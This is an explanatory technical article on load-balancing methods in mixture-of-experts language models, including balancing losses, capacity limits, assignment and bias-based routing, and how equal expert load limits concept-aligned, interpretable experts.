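# Load balancing and concept-aligned experts in mixture-of-experts models

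## Experts, routers and the uneven frequency of concepts

A mixture-of-experts model is a neural network that contains many smaller networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them on each input. Jacobs and co-authors proposed the basic form in 1991, with every expert running on every input, according to *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (Li, 2026), a survey written with the help of an AI tool. In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017) ran only a handful of experts out of as many as thousands, so the model could grow without a matching increase in computation per input. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, consider the design the dominant way to scale up large language models today.

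Training usually pushes all experts in a mixture-of-experts model toward equal use, but some concepts appear in text far more often than others. This conflicts with the division of labour that the name "expert" suggests, such as one expert for chemistry and another for French.

### One layer, step by step

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a list of numbers, the hidden state $x$, which passes through a stack of layers. In the common transformer design, every layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token separately. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the single feed-forward network with $N$ feed-forward networks called experts, $E_1, \dots, E_N$, and adds a router, which is a small, usually linear map. Each token goes through four steps.

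1. The router computes one score per expert, $r(x)_1, \dots, r(x)_N$.
2. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one: $\mathrm{softmax}(r)_i = e^{r_i} / \sum_j e^{r_j}$.
3. The $k$ experts with the highest scores process the token, and the others do no work on it. This is top-k routing.
4. The layer multiplies each of the $k$ outputs by its weight, sums them, and adds the result to the hidden state.

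Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024), in *OLMoE*, write the weighted sum as

$$y = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{Top-}k(r(x))} \mathrm{softmax}(r(x))_i \, E_i(x).$$

With four experts, $k = 2$, and scores of 2, 1, 0.1 and −1, the softmax weights are about 0.64, 0.23, 0.10 and 0.03, so experts 1 and 2 run and the layer outputs $0.64\,E_1(x) + 0.23\,E_2(x)$. Some models, including Shazeer's, apply the softmax only to the top $k$ experts, which here would give weights of 0.73 and 0.27. OLMoE, an open model from a team led by the Allen Institute for AI, has 64 experts in each layer and runs 8 of them per token, so it uses 1.3 billion of its 6.9 billion parameters on each token.

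Training adjusts only the experts that ran. In the example, experts 3 and 4 learn nothing from the token.

### Why training balances the load

The load share $f_i$ of expert $i$ is the fraction of all token assignments in a batch that go to that expert. If all $N$ experts are used equally, every $f_i$ equals $1/N$. Developers want load shares close to this for two reasons, which call for different remedies.

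Collapse is a training failure in which a few experts receive nearly all the tokens. Shazeer and colleagues saw their router repeatedly settle on the same few experts. Collapse reinforces itself because an expert that gets more tokens trains faster, which makes its outputs more useful and raises its scores further. Dead experts receive almost no tokens, so they barely train.

In their ablation, they trained a language model with 256 experts, four per token, on news sentences. Without load balancing, the busiest expert received 17.80 times the average load, and the model reached a perplexity of 39.8 (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better). When they added a penalty for unequal use, the busiest expert's load fell to between 1.07 and 1.47 times the average, and perplexity fell to about 35.6. A balanced model with only 32 experts scored 39.7, so the unbalanced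 model did about as well as one with an eighth of its experts. The published spread of loads implies a similar effective number of experts, about 25, calculated as one divided by the sum of the squared load shares. Penalty weights a hundred times apart gave nearly the same perplexity, which suggests that a light penalty is enough to prevent collapse, at least in a 2017 model of this kind.

A neglected expert can be slow to regain tokens even once it would be useful. *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Xu, Deng and Zeng, 2026) traces the delay to the softmax. When an expert's probability $p$ is tiny, the softmax passes back very little of the training signal to its score, and a given change in the score moves the probability very little. With two experts, where the neglected one is better by a constant margin, these effects multiply and $p$ grows at a rate proportional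 to $p^2$. Recovery time scales as $1/p$, so an expert at 0.1% needs about ten times as long as one at 1%. In the paper's idealized model with trainable experts, the neglected probabilities eventually settle above zero, so collapse there is a very long delay. However, that model blends the outputs of all experts. Under top-k routing, an expert outside the top $k$ gets no signal from the token, so recovery should be harder.

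The other reason is hardware. Large models spread the experts of a layer over many processors (GPUs) and send each token to the GPUs that hold its experts. The layer finishes only when the most heavily loaded GPU finishes, and the others sit idle until then. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TopoEP*, profiled Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 128 experts per layer and 8 per token. On mathematical text, the busiest expert in a layer carried on average 7.34 times the mean load, which means it processed about 46% of the tokens. On code, it carried 7.08 times the mean load. Li, Wang and So (2026), in *A Per-Step Load-Balancing Engine for Expert-Parallel MoE Serving*, measured the ratio of mean to maximum GPU load while the same model generated text. The ratio was 0.42 on 16 GPUs and 0.24 on 64, so about three quarters of the expert time reserved on 64 GPUs is wasted.

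Those figures come from a finished model tested on narrow kinds of text, so they are weak evidence of how evenly its load was spread over the whole training mix. A model with a balanced load across its training mix can still be very unbalanced on mathematics alone, as one would expect if its experts had specialized.

Engineers can also keep GPUs evenly busy without changing the router. Zhu and colleagues copy the busiest experts onto several GPUs and divide the tokens among the copies, so every token still goes to the experts that the router picked. Training ran 6.2% to 11.4% faster on 32 GPUs. Li's survey also distinguishes preventing collapse from keeping GPUs evenly busy, and notes that useful specialization may be uneven. Preventing collapse is therefore the stronger reason to balance the router's choices, because copying cannot train an expert that gets no tokens.

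Xu and colleagues point out that each input can concentrate on its own few experts while the total load stays balanced across experts. Balance rules out specialization only if the specialties differ in size.

### What a concept-aligned expert would be

Here, a concept is a recurring property of the input that a person can name, such as a topic, a word class or a syntactic pattern. A single-concept expert processes tokens from only one concept, while a mixed expert processes tokens from two or more. In a model with concept-aligned experts, most experts would be single-concept, and the list of experts that ran on a token could serve as a rough description of what the model was doing with it.

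Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what happens inside trained networks, want concept-aligned experts because single neurons, the obvious unit to study, are often hard to interpret. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they activate for several unrelated concepts, so knowing that one fired isn't enough to tell which concept was present.

The usual explanation is superposition. A network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction in activation space, with the directions nearly at right angles to one another. Because there are more concepts than neurons, a single neuron helps represent many of them.

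Sparse autoencoders are the standard tool for separating the concepts. Each is a small, separately trained network that rewrites an activation $h$ as a much longer list of numbers $z$, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds $h$ from $z$. In the form that *Latent Terms* (2026) describes, training minimizes $\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$, where $\hat{h}$ is the rebuilt activation and the second term penalizes nonzero entries in $z$. Each entry of $z$ is called a latent and often matches one nameable feature of the text.

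The drawback of autoencoders is that someone has to train one for every layer of interest, whereas experts come with the model. Herbst and colleagues treat the whole expert as the thing to explain, on the grounds that the router already restricts which tokens reach it. They had a language model write and test labels for hundreds of experts without training any autoencoder. Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) go further in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* and design a model, MoE-X, around the same property. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) notes that researchers still dispute how closely, if at all, ordinary experts line up with subjects.

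### How unequal the frequencies are

Words are the clearest example of uneven frequency. Under Zipf's law, a word's frequency falls as a power of its rank $r$ in the list ordered from most to least common. *Evolving language compositionality in a frequency-structured meaning space* (2026) gives the law as $f(r) \propto 1/r^{\alpha}$. For words in text, $\alpha$ is about 1, so the hundredth most common word appears about a hundredth as often as the most common. In a vocabulary of 50,000 words that followed the law exactly with $\alpha = 1$, the ten most common words would make up about a quarter of all text.

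Concepts are harder to count than words because nobody has a complete list of them. The nearest measurement is how often the latents of sparse autoencoders fire. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, ranked latents by firing frequency in two autoencoders from Gemma Scope, a public collection trained on Google's Gemma 2 language models. Between the 100th and 10,000th most frequent latents, frequency fell with a log-log slope of −0.74 (a 30-fold drop) in an autoencoder with about 16,000 latents and −0.57 (a 14-fold drop) in one with about 32,000. Zipf's law with an exponent of 1 would give a 100-fold drop.

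Some latents fire even more often, and work on the same collection uses "dense" for those that fire on more than a tenth of all tokens. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) argues that dense latents are real features of the model.

Those slopes can be read only loosely as the frequencies of concepts. Michaud and colleagues warn that latents may not match features one to one, since an autoencoder can learn combinations of features or spread many latents over a single feature. Spreading would make the measured curve too flat, because if ten latents share a common concept, each fires less often than the concept occurs. But other distortions may bias the curve differently, and nobody has measured the net effect.

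*Visual Words Meet BM25* (2026) also found power laws in autoencoders trained on an image model. Across seven sets of pictures, the exponents ranged from 1.20 to 2.32, which is steeper than for words. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a test bed of artificial data for sparse autoencoders, uses a Zipf distribution by default because concept frequencies in natural data follow power laws, and notes that very rare features are hard to learn. It seems safe to assume that concept frequencies are unequal, but the exact exponent for concepts in text is much less certain.

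### Equal use and one concept each

Some arithmetic shows why it isn't obvious that a model can use its experts equally while each stands for one concept. If all $N$ experts do equal work and each token uses $k$ of them, each expert processes a fraction $k/N$ of all tokens. The table shows this fraction for the expert counts that Li and Muennighoff and colleagues give.

| Model | Experts per layer | Experts per token | Tokens each expert processes under equal use |
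|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8×7B | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| OLMoE | 64 | 8 | 12.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 128 | 4 | 3.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 256 | 8 | 3.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 384 | 8 | 2.1% |

OLMoE was trained on about 4,060 billion tokens, of which 3,860 billion came from web pages, 101 billion from a collection of code, and 3.69 billion from English Wikipedia and Wikibooks. An expert's equal share of the work is 12.5% of tokens. An expert that processed all of the code and nothing else would do a fifth of that share, and one that processed only the encyclopedic text would do less than a hundredth. A source of text is a crude stand-in for a concept, and the web pages contain thousands of subjects, but narrower subjects account for even fewer tokens. To fill an equal share, a single-concept expert in OLMoE needs a concept present in at least an eighth of all tokens, which is above the one-tenth threshold for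 calling a latent "dense". A very general property, such as a word class, might be that common, but chemistry would not.

Larger expert counts ease the problem, since a fairly broad subject could supply the 2.1% of tokens that a balanced load assigns to each expert. Whether an expert can match a concept therefore depends partly on how narrow the concept is.

A developer could instead give each expert one concept and not balance the load. With 64 concepts that follow Zipf's law, 64 experts and one expert per token, the busiest expert would take about 21% of the tokens, or 13.5 times the average, and the least busy about 0.3%. The effective number of experts would be about 14. Judged by load alone, this model looks a lot like the collapsed 2017 model, even though each of its experts gets tokens to learn from.

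## How load is balanced by losses, capacity limits and biases

Every balancing method moves load shares toward $1/N$, but the methods differ in how much inequality they tolerate and in what happens to a token that would overload its expert. A small example puts numbers on the differences. Suppose text contains eight concepts with frequencies proportional to 1/rank, which is Zipf's law again. The layer has eight experts and runs one per token, and the router sends each concept to an expert of its own. A batch of 1,024 tokens then divides like this:

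| Concept | Share of tokens | Tokens in the batch | Tokens above a limit of 160 | Tokens to move for equal loads of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.8% | 377 | 217 | 249 out |
| 2 | 18.4% | 188 | 28 | 60 out |
| 3 | 12.3% | 126 | 0 | 2 in |
| 4 | 9.2% | 94 | 0 | 34 in |
| 5 | 7.4% | 75 | 0 | 53 in |
| 6 | 6.1% | 63 | 0 | 65 in |
| 7 | 5.3% | 54 | 0 | 74 in |
| 8 | 4.6% | 47 | 0 | 81 in |

The busiest expert carries 2.9 times the average load, and the effective number of experts is only 4.8.

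### Penalties for unequal use

In the 2017 ablation, the penalty that stopped the collapse was the squared coefficient of variation, which is the variance of the experts' loads divided by the square of their mean. Load shares average $1/N$, so for them it reduces to

$$\mathrm{CV}^2 = N\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i^2 - 1.$$

This is zero when all loads are equal and 0.65 in the example. It holds the same information as the effective number of experts, which equals $N/(1+\mathrm{CV}^2)$.

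Shazeer and colleagues could not use this formula directly in the training loss, because $f_i$ provides no gradient. Training adjusts each weight according to how the loss responds to a slight change in that weight. A slight change in a router score usually leaves the same experts in the top $k$, so each expert's token count does not change. Occasionally one expert overtakes another, and their counts each change by one. The derivative of $f_i$ is therefore zero except at these jumps, where it does not exist.

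They used two substitutes that change smoothly with the scores. The first is an expert's importance, the sum of its mixing weights over a batch. Experts with equal importance can still receive unequal numbers of tokens, since one may get a few tokens with large weights and another many tokens with small ones. The second therefore estimates each expert's load. They added random noise to the scores before the top-$k$ choice, computed the probability that each expert would make a token's top $k$ under a fresh draw of that expert's noise, and summed these probabilities over the batch. Penalizing only importance left the busiest expert with 1.47 times the average load, compared with 1.15 times when they penalized only the estimated load.

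Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *GShard*, arrived at a simpler loss while training a very large translation model. They started from the mean of the squared load shares and replaced one of the two factors $f_i$ with the mean routing probability $P_i$. Unlike $f_i$, $P_i$ carries a gradient, because it averages softmax outputs and these respond smoothly to every score. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, rescaled the result into the form that most later work copies:

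$$L_{\text{bal}} = \alpha\, N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i\, P_i.$$

The factor $N$ keeps the sum at 1 when all experts are used equally, however many there are. They set the weight $\alpha$ to 0.01 after trying values from $10^{-1}$ to $10^{-5}$.

Differentiating this loss shows what each factor does. For a token $x$ in a batch of $T$ tokens, with $p_j(x)$ the router's probability for expert $j$ and $r_j(x)$ its score,

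$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{bal}}}{\partial r_j(x)} = \frac{\alpha N}{T}\; p_j(x)\Big(f_j - \sum_{i} f_i\, p_i(x)\Big).$$

For each token, training lowers the score of any expert whose load share exceeds the average load share across experts, weighted by that token's routing probabilities, and raises the scores of the rest. The load shares set the size and direction of the change, and the gradient reaches the router's weights through the probabilities.

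The push is strongest on tokens that the router splits evenly between experts. A token split evenly between experts 1 and 8 of the example gets a push about 25 times as strong as one that goes to expert 1 with 99% probability and to expert 8 with 1%. If the router assigned each token to one expert with 100% probability, it would get no push, although its loss would still be above the uniform value. The balancing loss therefore probably has most of its effect early in training, before the routing has settled.

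When the router is nearly certain, $P_i$ is about equal to $f_i$, and the sum in the example is about 1.65, compared with a minimum of 1. At a weight of 0.01, the excess adds only 0.0065 to the loss for each mixture-of-experts layer. The main loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so this is equivalent to raising perplexity by about 0.65%. If keeping the eight concepts apart improves prediction by more than that, the total loss is lower when they stay apart. The balancing loss therefore encourages equal use without requiring it, and its strength depends on $\alpha$.

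The minimum of 1 also assumes that $P_i$ matches $f_i$, which may not hold. Suppose that one of two experts narrowly wins 60% of the tokens (0.51 to 0.49) and the other wins the remaining 40% with 99% probability. The mean routing probabilities are then 0.31 and 0.69, and the sum is 0.92, lower than under uniform use, even though the loads are 60 to 40. A low loss therefore doesn't prove that the loads are equal.

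Developers can also loosen the loss by changing what it penalizes. *DeepSeekMoE* (2024), whose design DeepSeek's later models follow, combines a loss of the usual form with one that balances groups of experts. It explains that to keep processors evenly busy, the experts on each processor need only add up to a fair share of the load, and that excessive constraints on individual experts harm performance. In the example, four processors could hold concepts 1 and 8, 2 and 7, 3 and 6, and 4 and 5. The sum computed over processors would then be 1.15, which removes most of the penalty without moving any tokens. Some interpretable architectures instead penalize only loads below a floor or above a ceiling.

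### Capacity limits and dropped tokens

A loss cannot guarantee that any particular batch is balanced, and hardware may need a guarantee. Fedus and colleagues trained on TPUs, Google's AI processors, which require a program to declare the size of every array in advance. They therefore reserved a fixed number of places on each expert:

$$\text{capacity} = \frac{\text{tokens in the batch}}{N} \times \text{capacity factor}.$$

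If an expert receives more tokens than its capacity, the surplus tokens, called dropped tokens, skip the expert and go on to the next layer unchanged. With 1,024 tokens, eight experts and a capacity factor of 1.25, each expert takes at most 160 tokens. In the example, 217 of the 377 tokens for the most common concept are dropped, as are 28 of the 188 for the next most common, so the layer drops 24% of the batch. Avoiding all drops would take a capacity factor of 2.95, with memory reserved for 3,016 tokens to process 1,024.

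In practice, Fedus and colleagues dropped less than 1% of tokens in most runs, so the loads in their models must have been far more even than in the example. The balancing loss, used alongside the limit, prevented most of the surplus. With loads this even, a tight limit did little harm to quality. When they cut the capacity factor of a 128-expert model from 2.0 to 1.0, training sped up from 860 to 1,000 examples per second, and the model reached a set quality threshold in 62.8 hours instead of 72.8. After the same number of training steps, its loss was worse by 0.007.

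Lepikhin and colleagues send each token to at most two experts, and a token counts as overflowed only when both are full. Their procedure keeps a running count of the tokens assigned to each expert, so whether a token gets a place depends on its position in the batch rather than on how much it would have gained from the expert.

A capacity limit also does not directly train the router. With one expert per token, a dropped token gets no output from the layer, so its prediction error produces no gradient for the expert or for the router's scores in that layer. The limit does not send the token to another expert either. With only a capacity limit, each of the eight experts in the example would still handle a single concept, and the most common concept would have the largest share of its tokens dropped. Lepikhin and colleagues give this overflow as the reason for adding a balancing loss to the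 limit.

### Assigning equal numbers of tokens

The surplus need not go to waste if the layer can send it elsewhere. Lewis, Bhosale and colleagues (2021), in *BASE Layers*, treat routing during training as an assignment problem. Let $s_{i,t}$ be the score of expert $i$ for token $t$, and $a(t)$ the expert that gets token $t$. Their layer looks for the assignment that solves

$$\max_{a} \sum_{t=1}^{T} s_{a(t),\,t} \quad \text{subject to each expert receiving exactly } T/N \text{ tokens.}$$

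In the example every expert gets 128 tokens. At least 309 of the 1,024 tokens, or 30%, must go to an expert other than the one for their concept. The expert for the rarest concept gets 47 tokens of that concept and 81 of other concepts. The objective favors moving the tokens that lose the least score.

Lewis and colleagues solve the problem with an auction algorithm, which raises the price of a place on a contested expert until every token has a place. Solving it for all tokens at once would be too slow, so each processor handles its own part of the batch. The tokens are first shuffled between processors at random, because neighboring tokens usually come from the same domain, and using all experts equally within a single document would make it hard for an expert to specialize in that domain.

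The method needs no balancing loss and drops no tokens. With each model trained on 128 GPUs for about 2.5 days, it roughly matched the paper's version of Shazeer's layer and reached a lower perplexity than the paper's version of the Switch layer, using somewhat fewer parameters than either. But at test time the layer goes back to sending each token to its highest-scoring expert. A balanced assignment depends on all tokens at once, so later words could influence how the layer processes earlier ones, and a model generating text doesn't have the later words yet.

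Expert-choice routing has the same problem, but worse. *The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), a survey, describes it as the reverse of ordinary routing, with each expert taking its highest-scoring tokens up to a fixed number. This makes the loads exactly equal, but the number of experts per token varies, and a token that scores highly for no expert may get none. In the example, expert 1 would take 128 tokens of the most common concept, and the other 249 would be processed only if they outscored other tokens for experts 2 to 8.

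Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, calculated how much information about future tokens expert choice can leak. The pattern of assignments can carry more than $k \log_2\frac{1-R}{R}$ bits per token in each layer, where $R = k/N$. With 16 experts, an average of two per token and nine layers, this comes to about 50 bits, more than enough to identify the next word. Since a language model is trained to predict that word, the leak can lower its loss without making it better at prediction. They then trained a model of 2 billion parameters with expert choice over chunks of 512 tokens and saw the loss fall abnormally, by about 10%. The fall shrank when they shuffled tokens between chunks. This is good evidence that the model exploited the leak, because shuffling hides the neighboring words but leaves the loads equal. According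 to Li, poor fit with one-token-at-a-time generation kept both expert choice and balanced assignment from replacing top-k routing in language models.

### A bias for each expert

Wang and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, proposed a method that keeps top-k routing and adds no loss. Loss-free balancing gives each expert a number $b_i$, its bias, which starts at zero. The layer runs the $k$ experts with the highest $s_{i,t} + b_i$. The bias affects only this choice, and the layer still weights the experts' outputs by the original scores $s_{i,t}$. After each batch, training counts the tokens $c_i$ that went to each expert and updates

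$$b_i \leftarrow b_i + u \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\bar{c} - c_i),$$

where $\bar{c}$ is the average count and $u$ is a small step, 0.001 in their main runs. An overused expert's bias goes down by $u$ and an underused expert's goes up by $u$. The update uses the previous batch's counts, so nothing leaks from future tokens.

In the example, the biases of experts 1 and 2 fall after the first batch and the other six rise. The gap in bias between expert 1 and expert 8 widens by 0.002 per batch. If every token of concept 1 scores at least 0.3 higher for expert 1 than for any other expert, none of these tokens moves for 150 batches. After that, the tokens with the smallest difference in score start going to other experts, and more follow as the gap widens, until expert 1 receives only 12.5% of tokens.

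Backpropagation treats the biases as constants, but a balancing loss sends a gradient into the router and back through earlier layers, where it can oppose the gradient that improves prediction. Wang and colleagues call the balancing loss's gradient the interference gradient. In their runs, small values of $\alpha$ gave poor balance and large values noticeably hurt the model. A bias can still harm specialization without this gradient, because it changes which tokens an expert trains on and the expert adapts to them.

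They compared the method with a balancing loss at $\alpha = 0.001$ in models with 64 experts per layer and 6 per token. The table gives the load of the busiest expert, relative to the average, over a validation set.

| Model and method | Perplexity | Busiest expert |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, balancing loss | 9.56 | 1.72 × average |
| 1 billion parameters, bias | 9.50 | 1.04 × average |
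| 3 billion parameters, balancing loss | 7.97 | 1.52 × average |
| 3 billion parameters, bias | 7.92 | 1.04 × average |

The bias improves balance a lot but quality only slightly. Perplexity falls from 9.56 to 9.50, a reduction of 0.006 in the loss, which is about the size of the whole balancing penalty in the eight-concept example. These models computed scores with a sigmoid, which rates each expert separately. With the usual softmax, the bias still corrected the balance, but perplexity improved only from 9.604 to 9.599.

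Teng, Li and Wen (2026) found that the bias did worse than a standard balancing loss when they used it as a baseline in *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training*, with models trained from scratch. Their larger model, with 10.3 billion parameters, averaged 64.3% on seven benchmarks with the bias and 66.3% with the loss. In a smaller model the gap was over three points. Their runs differ from Wang's in data, architecture and software, so it's hard to say what caused the reversal, but it seems unsafe to assume that removing the interference gradient makes a model better.

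### The bias as a price

*A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Han and Zhong, 2026) explains why such a crude update works. It starts by extending the assignment problem that Lewis and colleagues solve to $k$ experts per token. Let $x_{i,t}$ be 1 if token $t$ goes to expert $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $L = kT/N$ be the equal load. The aim is to maximize $\sum s_{i,t}\,x_{i,t}$ while giving every token $k$ experts and every expert $L$ tokens.

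A standard technique for such problems, the Lagrangian, turns a constraint into a term of the objective. It multiplies each expert's deviation from $L$ by a number $b_i$:

$$\sum_{i,t} s_{i,t}\,x_{i,t} + \sum_i b_i\Big(\sum_t x_{i,t} - L\Big) = \sum_{i,t}\,(s_{i,t} + b_i)\,x_{i,t} \;-\; L\sum_i b_i.$$

For fixed $b_i$, the best assignment gives each token the $k$ experts with the highest $s_{i,t} + b_i$, as loss-free balancing does. The theoretical update finds the right $b_i$ by changing each one in proportion to $L$ minus the expert's current load. DeepSeek's rule uses only the sign of that difference.

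The router sends a token wherever its score plus the bias $b_i$ is highest, so economists would call $-b_i$ the price of a place on expert $i$. If more than $L$ tokens choose an expert, its bias falls, and the tokens that benefit least from the expert go elsewhere. At balance, the difference between two experts' biases equals the score that the last token to move gave up. Lewis and colleagues run an auction to completion on every batch, whereas loss-free balancing updates each bias once per batch and carries it over to the next. Han and Zhong argue that the single update makes loss-free balancing practical, because running many steps in every layer would slow training.

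Han and Zhong also prove how close the loads get to equal. As Hernanz (2026) summarizes the result in *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance*, if the scores stay fixed and the step is small enough, every expert's count ends up within $N - 1$ tokens of its equal share. In the example, each expert would get between 121 and 135 tokens instead of 128. In Han and Zhong's training runs, with 64 experts and about 262,000 tokens per batch, the equal share is 24,576 tokens and the permitted error is 63, about a quarter of one percent. But the scores in a real model don't stay fixed. Han and Zhong extend the analysis to random scores, with a weaker guarantee and a different update. Hernanz points out that neither version accounts for how the scores would respond to the bias in training.

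*φ-Balancing for Mixture-of-Experts Training* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) changes the weight that the balancing loss puts on each expert's routing probability. The usual loss weights the probability that the router gives expert $i$ by $f_i$, which is recomputed for each batch and so reflects the batch's random makeup as well as any lasting imbalance. The paper instead computes the weight from $m_i$, a moving average of the mean routing probabilities, and its recommended form replaces $f_i$ with $\log m_i + 1$. The loss still sends a gradient into the router, but a single unusual batch affects it less.

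The bias also balances load more strictly than a balancing loss because it carries over from one update to the next. Under a balancing loss, the push toward equality is proportional to the current imbalance, and routing settles where that push equals the opposing gradient from the prediction task, so some imbalance remains. A bias keeps changing as long as an expert is over or under its share, so its effect accumulates until the loads are equal, no matter how much better the model predicts when the concepts are kept apart. For the busiest expert in the example, the loss adds a penalty of 0.0065 if the expert stays at 36.8% of tokens, a capacity limit cuts it off at 160 tokens and drops the rest, and the bias reduces its share to 12.5% without adding any gradient of its own.

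Models can still miss strict balance targets for a while. Hernanz trained small models, with 55 million and 108 million parameters active per token, to study how well the bias balances load under Muon, an optimizer that many recent models use in place of the older AdamW. Under Muon, the inputs to the first mixture-of-experts layer had a large component in common, which pushed every token towards the same experts. The bias took hundreds of steps to cancel this effect, and during that time the busiest expert averaged four to seven times its fair share of tokens. Larger models can also be unbalanced. In Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which used AdamW, the bias and a balancing loss, the busiest expert in the first mixture-of-experts layer had about 12 times its fair share after 12 trillion tokens, while in the median layer the busiest expert stayed near 1.2 times.

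### What recent models use

DeepSeek-V3, released at the end of 2024, relies mainly on the bias. It adds a small balancing loss to prevent extreme imbalance within each sequence, and it drops no tokens (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). Most leading open models have since followed, according to Hernanz, who compared their reports. DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5.3 combine the bias with a balancing loss, and MiMo-V2.6 uses the bias without one. Kimi K3 computes each bias directly from the distribution of router scores in the previous batch instead of using a fixed step, which, according to its report, adapts slowly or oscillates.

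Some recent models still train with a balancing loss, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b (2025) and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next (2026), which uses it in place of the bias. Models also differ in the set of tokens they count load over.

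## What the theory says about equal load and mixed experts

Exact balancing gives every expert the same number of tokens, but the number of tokens for each concept depends on the text. Finding how many experts can still serve only one concept each is a counting problem, and its simplest version has an exact answer.

### Counting single-concept experts

Assume that one expert processes each token, that all $N$ experts receive exactly equal loads, and that every token belongs to exactly one concept. Concept $c$ accounts for a share $p_c$ of the tokens. Each expert processes a share $1/N$, so a single-concept expert for $c$ uses up $1/N$ of the $p_c$ available. Concept $c$ can therefore fill at most $\lfloor p_c N \rfloor$ experts on its own, where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. Summing over concepts gives

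$$\text{single-concept experts} \le \sum_c \lfloor p_c N \rfloor, \qquad \text{mixed experts} \ge N - \sum_c \lfloor p_c N \rfloor.$$

A model can reach this limit by filling as many experts as possible with tokens from a single concept and then pooling the leftover tokens. Each concept's leftover is smaller than one expert's load, so every expert that gets leftover tokens must get them from at least two concepts.

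In the eight-concept example with eight experts, the values of $p_c N$ are 2.94, 1.47, 0.98, 0.74 and so on down to 0.37. The most common concept fills two experts and the next fills one. The third has 126 tokens, just short of the 128 an expert needs. So three experts are single-concept, covering only two concepts, and the other five are mixed.

With 128 experts, the same eight concepts fill 123 experts and leave five mixed. The best arrangement always has fewer mixed experts than concepts, because each concept has less than one expert's load left over after filling whole experts. If experts greatly outnumber concepts, equal load therefore forces only a small fraction of experts to be mixed.

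Real text has the opposite problem, because it contains far more fine-grained categories than the 8 to 128 experts of a typical layer, so several categories must go to the same expert (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, *RouterInterp*, 2026). For example, if 10,000 concepts have token shares proportional to 1/rank and 128 experts carry equal load, the most common concept has 10.2% of the tokens and fills 13 experts. The next five fill 6, 4, 3, 2 and 2, and the seven after that fill one each. No other concept is common enough to fill an expert, so at least 91 of the 128 experts must mix concepts. The table compares this with a model that has no balancing and gives each of the 127 most common concepts its own expert, with one expert for everything else.

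| | Equal loads | No balancing |
|---|---|---|
| Single-concept experts | 37 | 127 |
| Concepts that fill at least one expert | 13 | 127 |
| Mixed experts | 91 | 1 |
| Concepts per mixed expert | about 110 | 9,873 |
| Tokens that reach a single-concept expert | 29% | 55% |
| Load of the busiest expert | average | 57 × average |
| Effective number of experts | 128 | 4.6 |

Some experts must be mixed in both columns because there are more concepts than experts. Balancing changes how many experts are mixed and which tokens they process. It moves capacity from concepts ranked 14 to 127 by frequency, which lose their own experts, to the most frequent concepts, one of which takes up 13 experts.

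It isn't obvious which column is better for interpretability. Someone who wants experts that a single label describes would prefer the unbalanced model, while someone who wants to learn as much as possible about a token from the expert that ran on it would prefer the balanced one. Identifying one of these 10,000 concepts takes 9.5 bits of information on average, where one bit is the answer to an evenly split yes-or-no question. Knowing the expert supplies about 6.2 bits under equal loads and 4.1 bits without balancing. A mixed expert in the balanced model still narrows 10,000 concepts to about 110, while the catch-all expert in the unbalanced model takes 45% of the tokens and rules out hardly any concepts.

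Equal load conflicts with specialization only if the specialties differ in size. *LoRA-Mixer* (2025), a paper on routing among small add-on networks, leaves out this premise. It shows that the balancing loss $\sum_i P_i^2$, the sum of squared mean routing probabilities, is lowest when the probabilities are equal, and concludes from this alone that such losses hinder specialization.

Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026) deliberately removed that premise in *MoE Routing Testbed*. They trained small models on Wikipedia text in eight languages with different scripts, each supplying an eighth of the data, using 32 experts and four experts per token. Four experts can then serve each language, and each processes exactly its equal share, an eighth of the tokens. The design lets them study other causes of mixed experts separately from this one, but a good result in their setup is weak evidence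 about data whose domains differ in size.

### Whether the sharers are related

A mixed expert can still be coherent. Suppose text contains 16 equally common subjects and a model has eight experts. No single subject is common enough to fill an expert's equal share of the text, so all eight experts are mixed. One arrangement pairs biology with medicine and algebra with geometry, and another pairs biology with algebra and medicine with geometry. Both have exactly equal loads and eight mixed experts.

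Lasy and colleagues name the two possibilities. Under their Domain Specialisation Hypothesis, the categories that share an expert are similar, so the expert covers one broad domain. Under their Superposed Specialisation Hypothesis, the categories are dissimilar, so the expert covers a scattered collection of them. The pigeonhole principle is consistent with both hypotheses, and Lasy and colleagues treat the choice between them as a question for experiments on trained models.

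The same count applies to families of related concepts. A family $F$ with a share $q_F$ of the tokens can fill $\lfloor q_F N \rfloor$ experts with its own tokens. The remaining $N - \sum_F \lfloor q_F N \rfloor$ experts must each serve two or more families, and there are always fewer of these experts than families. With 128 experts and 20 broad families, equal load forces at most 19 experts to serve more than one family, and the other 109 or more can each serve a single family, however skewed the family sizes are. If most experts in a trained model turn out to combine unrelated concepts, exactly equal load over the whole training mix cannot explain this by itself.

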